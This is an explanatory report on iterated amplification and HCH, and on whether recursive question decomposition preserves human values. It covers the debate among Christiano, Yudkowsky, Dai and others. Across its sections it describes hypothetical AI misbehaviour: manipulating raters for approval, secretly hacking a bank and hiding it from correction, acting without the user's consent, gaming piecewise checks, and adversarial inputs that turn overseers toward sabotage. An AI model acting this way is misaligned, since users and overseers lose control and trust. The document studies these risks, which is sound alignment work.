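# Iterated amplification and recursive question decomposition: do the resulting systems keep human values?

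## How a question-answering system is built from people who split questions

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system to answer questions that no person can answer, or even check, unaided. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the system, and combines their replies into an answer. The system learns to give such answers by itself, and the improved system then helps the person with harder questions. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), published some of the underlying ideas in blog posts from 2016. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) set out a training procedure.

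If every step went perfectly, the finished system would answer questions as a vast hierarchy of people would, with each person handling one small question and consulting others below them. Even if all of these people meant well, the construction doesn't guarantee that the system as a whole would too, and the rest of this report is about whether it would.

### Answers that nobody can check

To train a model, developers need some signal of how well it is doing. A program can supply that signal for a game of Go by working out who won, and a person can supply it for image labelling. Christiano and colleagues are concerned with tasks where neither works, such as setting economic policy, designing a city's transit system or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these jobs or take in enough of the situation to judge someone else's attempt. Developers could in principle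 wait for results, but it takes about a decade to find out whether a transit system was a good idea.

In practice, developers use a proxy they can measure. User-reported satisfaction is a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society until a system is trained heavily on it and learns to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

The same difficulty arises in ordinary questions. Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on splitting questions, gives an example in its 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*. The talk contrasts persuading Bob to buy a book with finding a book that will help him. Anyone can check whether Bob bought the book, but to find a helpful one, somebody has to work out what Bob needs and what he would count as help, so defining success is part of the job. The person asking also usually knows less than the experts who answer.

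### HCH, the ideal version

The ideal behind the method is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano first published the definition on 29 January 2016. Reposting it under a username, paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, describes a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on down. Write H(Q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult a machine M. Then the definition is

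HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH).

This is circular, which causes trouble if Hugh is careless. If he passes every question on unchanged and repeats the reply, no one ever does any work, and any answer satisfies the equation. In the comments under the post, Vaniver suggests that Hugh avoid this by immediately answering whatever he can and splitting only what is too complicated, so that the questions shrink until someone can answer them. Hugh could also pass along a note of how far the question has already been split.

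Another commenter, cousin_it, raised the worse possibility that an answer might brainwash whoever reads it into returning the same answer, which would also fit the definition. Christiano agreed that when the chain of questions has no proper end, there is a class of solutions, and someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

### One question through three levels

Ought gives the example of someone deciding whether to get laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. Below, eight participants work on this question, each a copy of Hugh who sees only the question in their own row and the replies to their own subquestions. The main question, the three second-level subquestions and the two about Reddit and the clinical trial follow Ought. The swimmer, the other questions and all the answers were added for illustration.

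| Participant | Sees | Asks | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | Should I get laser eye surgery or keep my glasses? I swim most days and operations frighten me. | A, then B, then C | Keep the glasses and buy prescription goggles. |
| A | What factors matter in choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses? | A1, A2 | Appearance, cost, sport, sharpness of sight, complications |
| B | How do the two options compare on those factors? (list attached) | B1, B2 | Surgery is better for looks and sport, glasses for safety. Cost is about even over ten years. Goggles narrow the gap in sport. |
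| C | Given this comparison, what should a frequent swimmer who fears operations do? | Nothing | Glasses, with prescription goggles |
| A1 | What factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss? | Nothing; reads the posts | Appearance, cost, sport, complications |
| A2 | What factors does the most recent clinical trial mention? | Nothing; reads the trial | Sharpness of sight, complications |
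| B1 | How does surgery do on those factors? | Nothing; looks it up | One large payment, no glasses for most patients, some risk |
| B2 | How do glasses do on those factors? | Nothing; looks it up | Smaller repeated payments, no surgical risk, awkward in sport unless you buy goggles |

A1 reads ten posts and never learns that anyone is considering an operation. C does most of the weighing after reading only half a line about the person whose eyes would be operated on. The top participant knows the asker's situation best but has read none of the evidence.

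People make value judgements at every level of such a tree. C has to weigh fear against convenience, but A also makes a value judgement when choosing which factors to list. Christiano and colleagues split up the choice between two transit designs in the same way. Several levels down, under cost, one participant has to decide how much people should care about the present compared with the future.

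### How fast the tree grows

A tree of eight people is small. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a setup in which you have fifteen minutes for a task and can delegate up to 100 pieces of it to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also experiences fifteen minutes. If each of those copies has 100 assistants too, 10,101 people put in a total of about 2,500 hours, more than a working year, while you spend only fifteen minutes.

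Narrow trees also grow enormous, though it takes a few more levels. If every participant asks just two subquestions, there are two people one level below the top, four on the next level, and 2ⁿ on the nth. The 33rd level has about 8.6 billion participants, more than the Earth's population. The 100th has roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Christiano guessed that ten levels of people with one day and ten queries each (about 1.1 billion days of work in total) might get from no calculus to general relativity, provided they could pass around references to material too large to copy out. He was answering a question from cousin_it, and added that most people are less optimistic. But cousin_it objected that one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus.

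### The training loop

The full tree would require 10³⁰ people, so iterated amplification never builds it. Instead, it trains a model to replace whole branches of the tree. Below, X is the model and H is the person.

```
X ← an untrained model
repeat:
    for each question Q in a large set:
        record Q and Amplify(H, X, Q)
    X ← Distill(the recorded questions and answers)

Amplify(H, X, Q):
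    H reads Q
    up to k times:
        H writes a subquestion q and reads X(q)
    return the answer that H now gives to Q
```

In amplification, H consults copies of the current model, and so answers better than H or the model could alone. In distillation, a model learns to produce the same answers quickly and without H. The overseer is H together with those copies, since the model learns from their joint answers. H remains the same person throughout, and only the model improves.

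At the start X replies at random, so H ignores it and answers alone, and X learns to answer as H would unaided. In the second round each of H's assistants is as good as an unaided H, so X learns the answers of a two-level tree. After n rounds, if distillation makes no mistakes, X gives the answers of an n-level tree, at the price of n rounds of training in place of 2ⁿ people. Now take any question whose branches all come to an end within n levels. Further rounds change nothing for it, because X already gives the answer that H would give with X's help:

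X(Q) = Amplify(H, X, Q).

That is the definition of HCH with X as Hugh's machine. In this sense HCH is the limit of the loop, so anyone who wants to know what perfect training would produce can study HCH without considering machine learning yet.

Actual training only approximates the limit, and Christiano and colleagues expect the procedure inside the trained model will generally not match the tree. They tested their version on algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of H. This version runs all the steps in parallel and adds a second model that learns to imitate H's moves (which subquestion to ask next, what to conclude from the replies), so that H has to handle far fewer questions.

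The loop depends on H with several copies of X doing better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small. If ten copies together are 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from, and the next round starts from a better X.

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero improve in a similar way. A search through possible moves finds better ones than the network would pick without searching, and the network then trains on the results of the search. The rules of Go determine who has won, but iterated amplification has no such outside score. Christiano and colleagues place the goal entirely in how H splits questions and combines the answers, so H's values can enter the system only through those steps.

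### Imitation, reward and longer conversations

The loop above trains the model by imitation, teaching it to predict the answers the overseer writes. For a prediction algorithm P, Christiano calls the result HCHᴾ, meaning P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This differs from P's prediction of HCH itself, because a person can write training examples with the current model's help, but nobody can produce examples of what the infinite tree would say.

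In training by reward, the model proposes answers, the overseer rates them, and the model learns to propose answers that get high ratings. Christiano calls this max-HCHᴬ, where A is a learning algorithm that maximises the evaluation a human gives after consulting max-HCHᴬ. Ought calls it factored evaluation. A third variant replaces the machine with a prediction market. For example, in factored evaluation, two experts might disagree about the eye operation, one pointing to complications and the other to ten years of saved costs, and the asker can't tell who is right. The asker then puts easier questions to experts, who may disagree again, until they only disagree about which of two lists better matches ten Reddit posts. Anyone can read the posts and reward the better list.

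Neither HCHᴾ nor max-HCHᴬ can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano suspected in 2016 that the reward version, max-HCHᴬ, could probably make full use of its algorithm and that the imitation version, HCHᴾ, probably could not. The reward version's extra freedom is both an advantage and a risk, because a model optimized for high ratings may find answers that no participant would have written.

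Versions of HCH also differ in how much the participants can say to each other. In the basic version, often called weak HCH, a participant receives a question, returns one answer, and the exchange ends. If the top participant in the eye surgery tree wants to know whether B counted the price of goggles, they must ask a new copy and explain everything again. In strong HCH they can write back to B. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a system in which every reply comes with a pointer, which serves as an address for the participant as they were just after replying. The recipient can send more messages to that address or pass it on to someone else.

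Pointers can also stand for data, so a participant can hand over a whole book without having read it. Ought observes that once participants can both delegate and use pointers, the tree can in principle carry out any computation. Real people cannot return to an earlier state of mind on request, so Ought gives each message to a different worker, who continues from written notes.

### What "inheriting human values" can mean

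The question of whether such a system would share its participants' values has at least three meanings, which the following sections cover separately.

The most ambitious claim is that the system gives the answer the person would reach after very long thought. Christiano offered HCH as the best way he then knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", but he also said it had plenty of problems. The table above shows one of them. The tree consists of many people who each think briefly, and it takes an argument to show that they would reach the same answer as one person thinking for a very long time.

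A more modest aim is to build a corrigible system, one that tries to help the user and keeps the user informed and able to correct it. This requires much less knowledge of anybody's values. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* reports Christiano's view that a system whose picture of human preferences is even roughly right will "ask the user what to do" and won't manipulate them, and that this behaviour will eventually lead to a good outcome. A corrigible system could still give the swimmer poor advice, but it would say how unsure it was and drop the advice when the swimmer objected.

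A weaker requirement is that the system contain no process that works against the person. Such a process might be a part of the tree, or of the trained model, that searches for whatever wording gets the top participant to approve the operation, whether or not the operation is a good idea. A tree could meet this requirement and still be very confused about eye surgery. Christiano, whom *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* quotes at length, plans to start with weak agents that do no "problematic optimization" inside, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He does not claim that a whole made of aligned parts is automatically aligned.

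A system can also meet the most ambitious standard, the long-thought one, and fail the modest standard of corrigibility. It might work out exactly what the swimmer would want after years of reflection, then arrange the operation without asking. When the participants and the asker are different people, the long-thought standard concerns the participants' judgement, while corrigibility concerns how the system treats the asker.

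Christiano expected that the more guarded the human in the tree was, the less capable the system would be and the more likely it would be to reflect that human's interests. He left open whether a prudent person could have a system that was both capable and likely to reflect the human's interests.

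## The argument that the tree keeps a person's values, and the main objection

The usual argument that the tree keeps a person's values is an induction. Its defenders start with one system that behaves well, argue that each round of amplification and distillation preserves the good behaviour, and conclude that every later system behaves well too.

Good behaviour here means alignment in a narrow sense. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do, even if it fails. In the discussion under his 2018 post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai imagines asking a system to make some money. The system secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that Dai thinks this is wrong. Christiano classes that as incompetence, but he would call the system incorrigible if it had kept the hack secret because it expected Dai to correct it. So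 even a sound induction would only rule out a tree that works against the asker, not one that makes mistakes.

### The induction

Ajeya Cotra set out the argument in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), using a personal assistant as her example. As numbered premises, it goes like this:

1. The first model is aligned, because it learns to do each task as a decent person, H, would do it.
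2. If a model is aligned, then H working with many copies of it is aligned too.
3. If that group is aligned, then so is a new model that learns to reproduce the group's answers.
4. So the model is aligned after every round.

In Cotra's example, H asks one copy to find a time for the client's team meetings, another to order the client's lunch and a third to balance the client's budget. Each copy does its errand as a human assistant would. Because of this, Cotra writes, "we can hope" that the whole group stays aligned, and she uses the same words about the model that learns from the group. She lists both among the properties that must hold for the method to work, and says the list is probably incomplete.

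In HCH, the ideal version, the copies of Hugh are perfect, so if Hugh is decent, each copy is decent, and training loses nothing. The whole argument then depends on the premise about groups. Real training produces imperfect copies, which is a separate problem.

The version trained by imitation is safe only if the group it imitates is safe, although one reader of Cotra's post thought it was safe because imitation itself is. If H has two assistants in each round, then after ten rounds even a perfect imitation does whatever a group of 1,023 people would do.

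*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of Cotra's assumptions, goes further and denies that "preserve alignment" is a valid concept. It also notes that many informal accounts give later models more important or more general tasks than earlier ones. This makes an inductive argument harder to make, because the same property has to be passed on at every step. A model can be aligned with H's definite wishes about lunch, but H may have no settled wishes about how to run an economy, and then it isn't clear what an aligned model would be trying to do.

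### Hubinger's version

Another argument for inheritance does not reason from good parts to a good whole. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) starts by separating the question of whether we would like a model that did perfectly on its training objective from the question of whether training will produce a model that pursues that objective. When amplification works by imitation, the first question is about HCH, which a model could match exactly only with infinite data, size and training time.

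He answers that HCH consists entirely of humans, and developers can control what those humans do. The developers should therefore be able to make sure that all the "optimization power" comes from the humans, which would hopefully make the system safe.

Optimization power is the ability to search through many possibilities and find ones that do well by some standard. People use it when they plan, but evolution has it without any planning, and a question tree could too. If some phrase makes everyone who reads it repeat it in their answer, the phrase will spread through the tree even if no participant wants it to. Hubinger mentions this sort of process, memetic selection, as something developers would have to keep out.

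His claim depends heavily on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow, and he accepts that they might carry out a misaligned policy by accident or on purpose. It also doesn't address whether the participants' efforts combine into a good answer. In the eye surgery tree, A looks for factors that matter, B compares the options fairly, and C gives the best advice C can. All the optimization comes from people, but nobody is responsible for checking that A's list contains what the swimmer cares about most.

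Discussing the same claim, Hubinger wrote more bluntly that HCH is just a bunch of humans. He argued that if you can instruct them not to do things like run arbitrary computer programs by hand, there is a strong case that the whole is aligned. One reader replied that human society is also a bunch of humans, and it often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. Another pointed out that alignment is trivial if you allow any instructions at all, since you could tell everyone to answer only simple arithmetic questions.

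Hubinger accepted the point about arithmetic. He said he meant that actual people with careful instructions are more likely to produce a tree that is too weak to compete than one that is misaligned. The arithmetic tree shows that the inheritance claim has to be that the tree keeps H's values while being capable enough to be worth building.

### What would carry over

People disagree about what the tree inherits if the induction works. A philosophy graduate student argued in an essay defending HCH that if we choose the person carefully, we can be sure the tree will share that person's goals, and ours. The student added that if the person wouldn't deliberately mislead us, the tree wouldn't either. A commenter on the essay disagreed with nearly all of this.

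A person's values might carry over to the tree, but their goals might not. Values are what a person ultimately cares about, and goals also depend on what the person is able to do. The commenter compares a person with the same person given a trillion dollars. You can't infer that the rich one would never do something just because the poor one never did. Similarly, Hugh at the top of a huge tree has far more thinking available than Hugh alone at his desk. Hugh may never have misled anyone, but the participants might conclude that the people asking the questions are making a terrible moral mistake and that there is no time left to persuade them honestly. Given his own values, Hugh might then think he should mislead them.

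The commenter also says that anyone chosen as H will have values that differ from other people's in some respects, so even a perfect tree of H will too. In practice H would probably be a team of researchers with software and outside consultants, and the tree would inherit whatever values result from how that team works.

The third correction is that an aligned tree may not answer the question it is given. Suppose someone asks H for the capital of France, and H knows that replying "42" will save the world and that any other reply will doom it. H answers "42", and so does a perfect HCH, which fails at the task because it is aligned.

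This example is contrived, but the commenter also gives a more ordinary one. Suppose a good answer to your question would improve the world a little, and the participants know of another question whose answer would improve it a thousand times as much. If they care about the world, they will answer the other question. They are then choosing the questions as well as the answers, so it's hard to keep calling the tree a tool.

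The essay's author replied that it would be enough to begin with a meek research assistant, which would work on whatever you asked, even if you asked the wrong things, and could help build a better system later. The commenter did not object to that aim but had seen no argument that the method achieves it. The case for alignment was that the system imitates H. A meek system would have to stop imitating H whenever H would refuse the task, and then there would have to be some other reason to expect it to be aligned. Discarding off-topic replies wouldn't help much, because an H who badly wants to say "42" will look for some permitted way to say it.

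The "42" example shows that a tree that imitates H is only as obedient as H, and H's obedience may change when H has a billion assistants. It doesn't show that an aligned tree would often ignore its instructions. The example is persuasive because it involves a rule that H can't explain. Usually H could write "Paris" and add a warning, and someone who cares about leaving the asker in charge would do that.

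### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, challenged the premise about groups in 2018. He began by saying that a system of aligned parts doesn't always have aligned output, which he expected Christiano to accept. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, and Yudkowsky wanted to know what it was.

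He made the point with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for turning strings of Chinese characters into other strings. People outside the room receive sensible replies in Chinese. Searle used this to argue that a computer program cannot understand a language, since the man follows the rules perfectly without understanding any Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. But then the man has no influence over what the room says. If the room's replies include a dinner order, he can't make it reflect his own taste in food, because he doesn't know which characters mean which foods.

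Yudkowsky thought HCH might be a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Christiano had described to him a system of people who each live for one day and pass around the phone numbers of other participants, while nobody has any idea of the global picture. In Yudkowsky's view, a person's alignment applies to what that person understands. If the group understands something that none of its members does, their good intentions have no obvious way of influencing it.

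As a test, he then asked how a large number of smart people would invent Hessian-free optimization if each started out knowing only arithmetic and had one day to work, which is just enough time to learn algebra.

Hessian-free optimization is a method for training neural networks, which means repeatedly adjusting a network's weights to make its errors smaller. The first derivatives of the error give the direction to move each weight. The second derivatives describe how the first derivatives change as the weights move, which helps you decide how far to go. There is a second derivative for every pair of weights, so the full table of them, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights (counting each pair in both orders). Hessian-free optimization uses the information in this table without writing it out.

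Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization because he could think of no everyday picture that explains it, whereas a second derivative can be explained as acceleration. He didn't think any metaphor would let someone without calculus use the method in a design. Even if one existed, he thought that person would be very unlikely to come up with it.

He couldn't see how the one-day workers would succeed unless they were running a program they didn't understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. In that case their kindness wouldn't matter. Even if they had permission to break the rules whenever they saw something wrong, they couldn't tell whether the group was using Hessian-free optimization for good or evil, because they don't understand it.

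Yudkowsky also considered whether the group could become clever by searching for answers that its participants approve of, much as evolution selects for animals that survive. But he expected that something much smarter than its judges, if trained to win their approval, would manipulate them. He remarked that people "are not secure systems". Christiano agreed that aligned participants can carry out unaligned optimization, and said that "we're back to square one" if they do.

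This objection depends partly on how much time each person gets. Yudkowsky said he believed that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do nice things. But the model needs many examples to learn from, and nobody could collect enough if each took a month, so each participant gets one day. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expects people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each has only a short time.

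### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied that misalignment comes from "specific optimization pressures", and that he planned to avoid creating the harmful ones. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can break thinking into pieces. He hoped to settle it by finding and trying simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

Well-meaning people can easily create such a pressure. In the discussion under Dai's post, Christiano gives the example of a participant who wants to help a user with breakfast and asks, "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" Whoever answers this harmless-sounding question has to look only for speed, and the fastest way might involve things the user would hate. Christiano would rather ask for the fastest way that also leaves the user in control, or for a fast way together with its pros and cons.

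Christiano makes the same point about a question that sounds much wiser. Suppose one participant works out what the user values and another asks which behaviour is best according to those values. The description of the values is bound to be slightly wrong. A participant who is only trying to do well according to that description has no reason to find out where it is wrong, and a user who tries to correct them is an obstacle. Christiano would instead ask, "Given that my best guess about the user's values is this, what should I do?" A participant answering that question should remember that the description is only a guess about a real person, and that it might be worth asking that person. And if a participant planning backwards from the goal arrives at "make sure nobody can stop me", they should notice that this step is bad.

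In the eye surgery tree, C asked "what should a frequent swimmer who fears operations do?", which is close to what Christiano recommends. Someone equally kind could have asked which option gives a frequent swimmer the best eyesight in the pool. A participant could answer that question well and still push the swimmer towards an operation.

These examples support Christiano's claim that misalignment has specific causes. They also suggest that much depends on the exact wording of the questions. Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do to be corrigible.

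Later in the same discussion, Christiano conceded: "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned." He said there is no automatic reason for amplification to preserve alignment, and although he hoped to show by induction that it does, the argument "isn't trivial". Dai had asked why Christiano would call H aligned and the resulting AI unaligned, when H could make the same mistakes by thinking for long enough. Christiano replied that if he carried out a long computation himself, the computation could be unaligned even though he was aligned.

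In a later exchange, Yudkowsky also objected that if you knew how to check each small step of thinking for a property that would make the whole both intelligent and aligned, you would already know how to build an aligned system and wouldn't need the tree. When people want an aeroplane, he wrote, they don't work out how to build birds and then join lots of birds together. Christiano agreed that any safe way of amplifying could probably also give you a safe AI without amplification, though it would need far more computation. He called this a great reason to think that amplification will be hard. But as he had told Dai, you might find an algorithm that works but is hopelessly slow, and amplification could make it fast enough to use. So the tree might be worth having even if Yudkowsky is right that it can't supply the missing idea of how to make a system aligned.

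### What the counterexample proves

Yudkowsky's example proves that the inference "every participant is aligned, therefore the group is aligned" is invalid. The inference is a claim about all groups, so one group of good people running a harmful program by hand is enough to refute it, even though nobody would build such a group. Christiano, who invented the induction argument, doesn't dispute this and has given up the simple version.

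The example doesn't show how often trees go wrong. Ought observed that a tree whose participants can delegate and pass pointers can in principle carry out any computation. So for every program, harmful or harmless, there is a tree of decent people who run it, and we can't learn much from the fact that bad trees exist. We need to know which trees decent people would produce, given their instructions and the questions they receive.

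The people operating Yudkowsky's program also understand nothing about what it does, but that isn't true of every tree. In the eye surgery tree, each participant understands their own question, and the top participant understands the final advice well enough to reject it. Even so, this tree somewhat resembles the Chinese Room, because A1 doesn't know that anyone is considering an operation and so couldn't object to it if there were a reason to.

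You can often judge whether a method is being used for good or evil by knowing only what it is for, so Yudkowsky is probably wrong that people must understand Hessian-free optimization to tell how the group is using it. A hospital manager can refuse to buy a machine for a cruel purpose without knowing any physics, and a participant near the top of the tree may know why someone wants a neural network without knowing how to train it. Yudkowsky's argument is much more convincing when the harm comes from the method itself. For example, the trained network might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Only someone who understands the training could predict that, and a tree of one-day workers may not include such a person.

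This suggests that the danger grows the further the tree's abilities exceed those of its members. A tree that mostly saves them time, by reading posts and looking up prices, does work that any of them could check. Unfortunately, the trees that would justify all this effort are those that make discoveries none of their members could follow, and these trees have to keep some of their understanding in the arrangement of the messages.

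Experiments are needed to show how often groups go wrong, but some evidence from AI models supports the worry. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports that groups of aligned models working on 12 business tasks produced more useful but less aligned solutions than a single aligned model did.

### Premises that might repair the argument

Christiano mentioned two ways to repair the induction: changing how amplification works, or strengthening the property that each round passes on. Mathematicians often do the latter when they can't show that a property survives each step. They look for a stronger property that does survive and that implies the one they wanted. Here, for example, "trying to do what the user wants" might become "trying to do what the user wants, and never starting a search whose effects nobody can check", though nobody has shown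 that this version survives amplification either.

One possible condition is Christiano's own requirement that amplification add no harmful optimization. If it holds, nothing in the tree works against the user. But participants can follow this requirement only if they can recognise harmful optimization, and Christiano listed the need to better understand which forms of optimization cause trouble as an open problem.

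Cotra's list contains another candidate, although she included it for the sake of capability. She supposes that people above some threshold of general ability could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could, given enough time, memory and similarly intelligent assistants, and that some human experts are above this threshold. If people could do all this by methods they understand, they would never have to rely on a program they don't understand, and Yudkowsky's dilemma would disappear. But Cotra's premise doesn't require them to understand their methods, since a group could pass her threshold by blindly following the rules of a very clever program.

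Christiano also hopes that a corrigible system would correct its own errors. Even if it had a slightly wrong idea of what the overseer wants, it would still prefer to build successors that share the overseer's real preferences, because it would know that the overseer wants that idea to improve. Developers would then only have to get close enough for later rounds to bring the system closer, which Christiano calls a broad basin of attraction.

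*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes this picture, arguing that the basin is essentially an abstract way of describing engineers who test a design, find problems and fix them. If so, the correction depends on people being able to find the problems. Even if the basin exists, it can't replace the premise about groups, because we would still need a reason to think that a group of corrigible participants starts inside it. Christiano himself described putting agents together without adding new incorrigible optimization as "tricky".

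*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit recent attempt to name the missing premise. It calls the premise the part-to-complete generalization hypothesis: if the solutions to the subtasks are aligned, the complete solution will be too. The paper's proposal differs from iterated amplification because an AI planner, not a person, splits the task. A human-level AI, which people keep up to date with their changing values, solves each subtask and judges whether the solution is aligned. The planner then combines the solutions, and a program checks whether the result is correct. The planner is rewarded for a correct result and for each subtask solution judged aligned, but nobody judges whether the complete solution is aligned.

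Mai and colleagues illustrate the risk with a dinner reservation, which they split into three subtasks: ask one person which restaurants they like, find a restaurant that everyone likes, and book a table. None of these is wrong in itself. A good planner asks everybody, finds a restaurant they all like and books one table. A bad planner books every restaurant each person mentions right after asking them, and only then looks for one they have in common. If five people each name three restaurants, the bad planner makes 15 bookings instead of one.

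The bad planner books a restaurant that everyone likes if there is one. A program that only checked whether the group had a suitable table would therefore accept the plan, and so would a judge who looked at the three subtasks one at a time. The paper also claims that cheating would be harder for a system because every piece has to pass inspection. The restaurant example counts against this claim, because every piece passes even though the subtasks are in the wrong order.

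The hypothesis borrows its hope from experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker one and seems to pick up what the weaker one was getting at. Mai and colleagues suspect that a planner could similarly understand the intention behind the judgements of its subtasks. They haven't tested this, and they say that the success of their approach hinges on it. They do suggest three ways to make it more likely:

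- **Limit how the planner can combine pieces.** A ban on putting one loop inside another would have prevented the 15 bookings.
- **Keep the subtasks fairly hard,** at about the level that a human can understand and verify. If they are simpler than that, more of the difficult thinking ends up in the way the planner combines them.
- **Show the judge a summary of the complete solution,** even if the judge can't follow all the details.

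The advice about hard subtasks is close to Yudkowsky's objection. If you make the subtasks small enough for anyone to handle, you move the intelligence into the connections between them, where the people handling the subtasks can't see it.

Human decomposition has one advantage over an AI planner because, in HCH, the person who splits a question also combines the replies, so a decent human sees every combination. Anyone planning the dinner alone would notice that they were about to book 15 tables. But in a deep tree, one participant might decide to deal with the guests one at a time, and another, several levels down, might be told only to book the restaurants on a list of three. Each would be acting sensibly without seeing that the total was 15 bookings.

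## What is lost when a judgement is split into small pieces

The participant who books three restaurants doesn't know that others are booking tables too, but a longer message could supply that fact. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophical side of AI safety, argued in 2018 that small tasks also keep people from using skills they already have, which no message can fix. If he is right, a tree could be tactless and inconsiderate as a whole even if everyone in it is tactful and considerate.

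### Skills that need the whole sentence

Dai's argument in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* starts with a translator fluent in French and English, who has learned from an enormous number of examples and can't explain most of what they know. Dai compares this knowledge to the connection weights deep inside a neural network. The translator can only use it when given the kind of input they learned from, which is whole sentences in context. If twenty fluent translators are given one word each, they can't use most of their skill.

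Christiano agrees and credits Dai with the example. *Universality and security amplification*, the proposal Dai was answering, suggests splitting tasks anyway and accepting the loss. No translator would look at a whole sentence, so the translations would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might contain no knowledge of French and could only recommend a dictionary. Christiano calls the remaining person an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough of these overseers together could still become very capable, partly by learning to use outside sources such as human experts.

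A bad translation into French is only a loss of competence. But anyone who splits a task must also understand what the asker means and keep the asker in control, and Dai thinks people do both in much the same way that they translate.

Language is hard to understand because it is ambiguous. One of Christiano's examples is the phrase "something you design for the present", which he takes to mean something designed for use at the time it is designed, but "the present" could also mean a birthday present. A participant who sees only the phrase has to guess which meaning is intended, and one with a shallow grasp of English won't notice the ambiguity.

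When Dai tries to be corrigible himself, he builds a picture of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to work out what the request means. Then he looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and, above all, leaves the user in control. He can't observe most of this process in himself, so he couldn't write it down for others to carry out in pieces.

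A friend who talked to the swimmer about eye surgery might notice that they kept bringing up their fear and never mentioned the price, and suspect that they wanted permission to say no. In the tree, C is told only about "a frequent swimmer who fears operations" and treats the fear as one consideration among several. Dai expects a tree of small tasks to be literal-minded in this way, with little sense of what people want or need.

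Dai considered a possible solution in which a sufficiently amplified system learns about helpfulness from books, videos and conversations with people. But the system might manipulate people who see whole cases and then learn from their corrupted judgement, while people who see only fragments can't supply what is missing. Dai also wondered why anyone would do this through a tree of subquestions when they could train a model directly on the same material. He concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that he couldn't see how.

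The argument is an analogy, and it is stronger for understanding than for keeping people in control. Doctors follow written rules about consent, such as explaining the risks and stopping when the patient says stop, and these rules protect patients even when the doctor has little tact. But the doctor has the patient in the room, while someone answering one small piece of a question may have no contact with the person affected.

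### Translating in fragments

Dai asked Christiano to show how a tree would find the meaning of a real twenty-word sentence about undisciplined children, which Dai chose because it was subtly ambiguous. Christiano proposed cutting the sentence in two, asking for the plausible meanings of each half, and then asking what each pair of meanings would mean together and how plausible the combined meaning was. The tree does this for every possible cut, and splits each half the same way until it reaches single words.

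A twenty-word sentence can be cut in two at 19 places. Working through the full tree of cuts means interpreting a phrase 3¹⁹ (about 1.2 billion) times, although the sentence contains only about 210 different phrases. A trained model would make this practical, since it could answer for whole branches. Christiano thought the method would find the obvious meaning. He wasn't sure it could find the less obvious one without searching a very large database or deliberately looking for nearby meanings that a writer might have confused with the obvious one.

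Splitting a judgement into small steps can probably still reproduce much of what a fluent reader does without thinking. But it is hard to notice this way that a sentence has a second meaning, which is the ability Dai said a literal-minded overseer would lack.

The method also requires a lot of explicit linguistics. Dai pointed out that existing translation programs learn from pairs of sentences without any linguistics, and that linguistics might be harder for a model to learn than translation. Christiano agreed that iterated amplification in general requires the trained model to be able to learn the intermediate steps as well as the final task.

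Correcting mistakes is harder too. If a customer sends back a bad translation, training can slightly adjust all of a neural network's weights, but in a tree someone has to find the participant who went wrong. Checking whether each intermediate result makes sense, as a programmer would, takes a feel for the language that nobody in the tree can use.

### Why anyone would want small pieces

A participant who sees only a little information at a time is harder to manipulate. Christiano worries about messages that would make a well-meaning person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Consulting more copies of the same person doesn't help, because an argument that convinces one copy will convince the others. But if questions are short enough, developers can look for the dangerous ones in advance.

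Christiano estimated that ten people working 40 hours a week, each trying a new question every 30 seconds, would try about 2 million questions a year. He thought they would find attacks at least ten to a thousand times as often by searching deliberately as by trying questions at random, so he thought it would be easy to test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contained an attack. He felt "pretty safe" relying on that many and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, which would take 5 × 10²³ years to try at 2 million a year.

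These limits allow very little text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ two-word phrases. Ordinary English is more predictable than arbitrary combinations of words, so William Saunders, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, estimated that 10⁸ inputs correspond to about ten words of English and 10³⁰ to about 38. C's question about the frequent swimmer has twelve words, not counting the comparison C must read to answer it.

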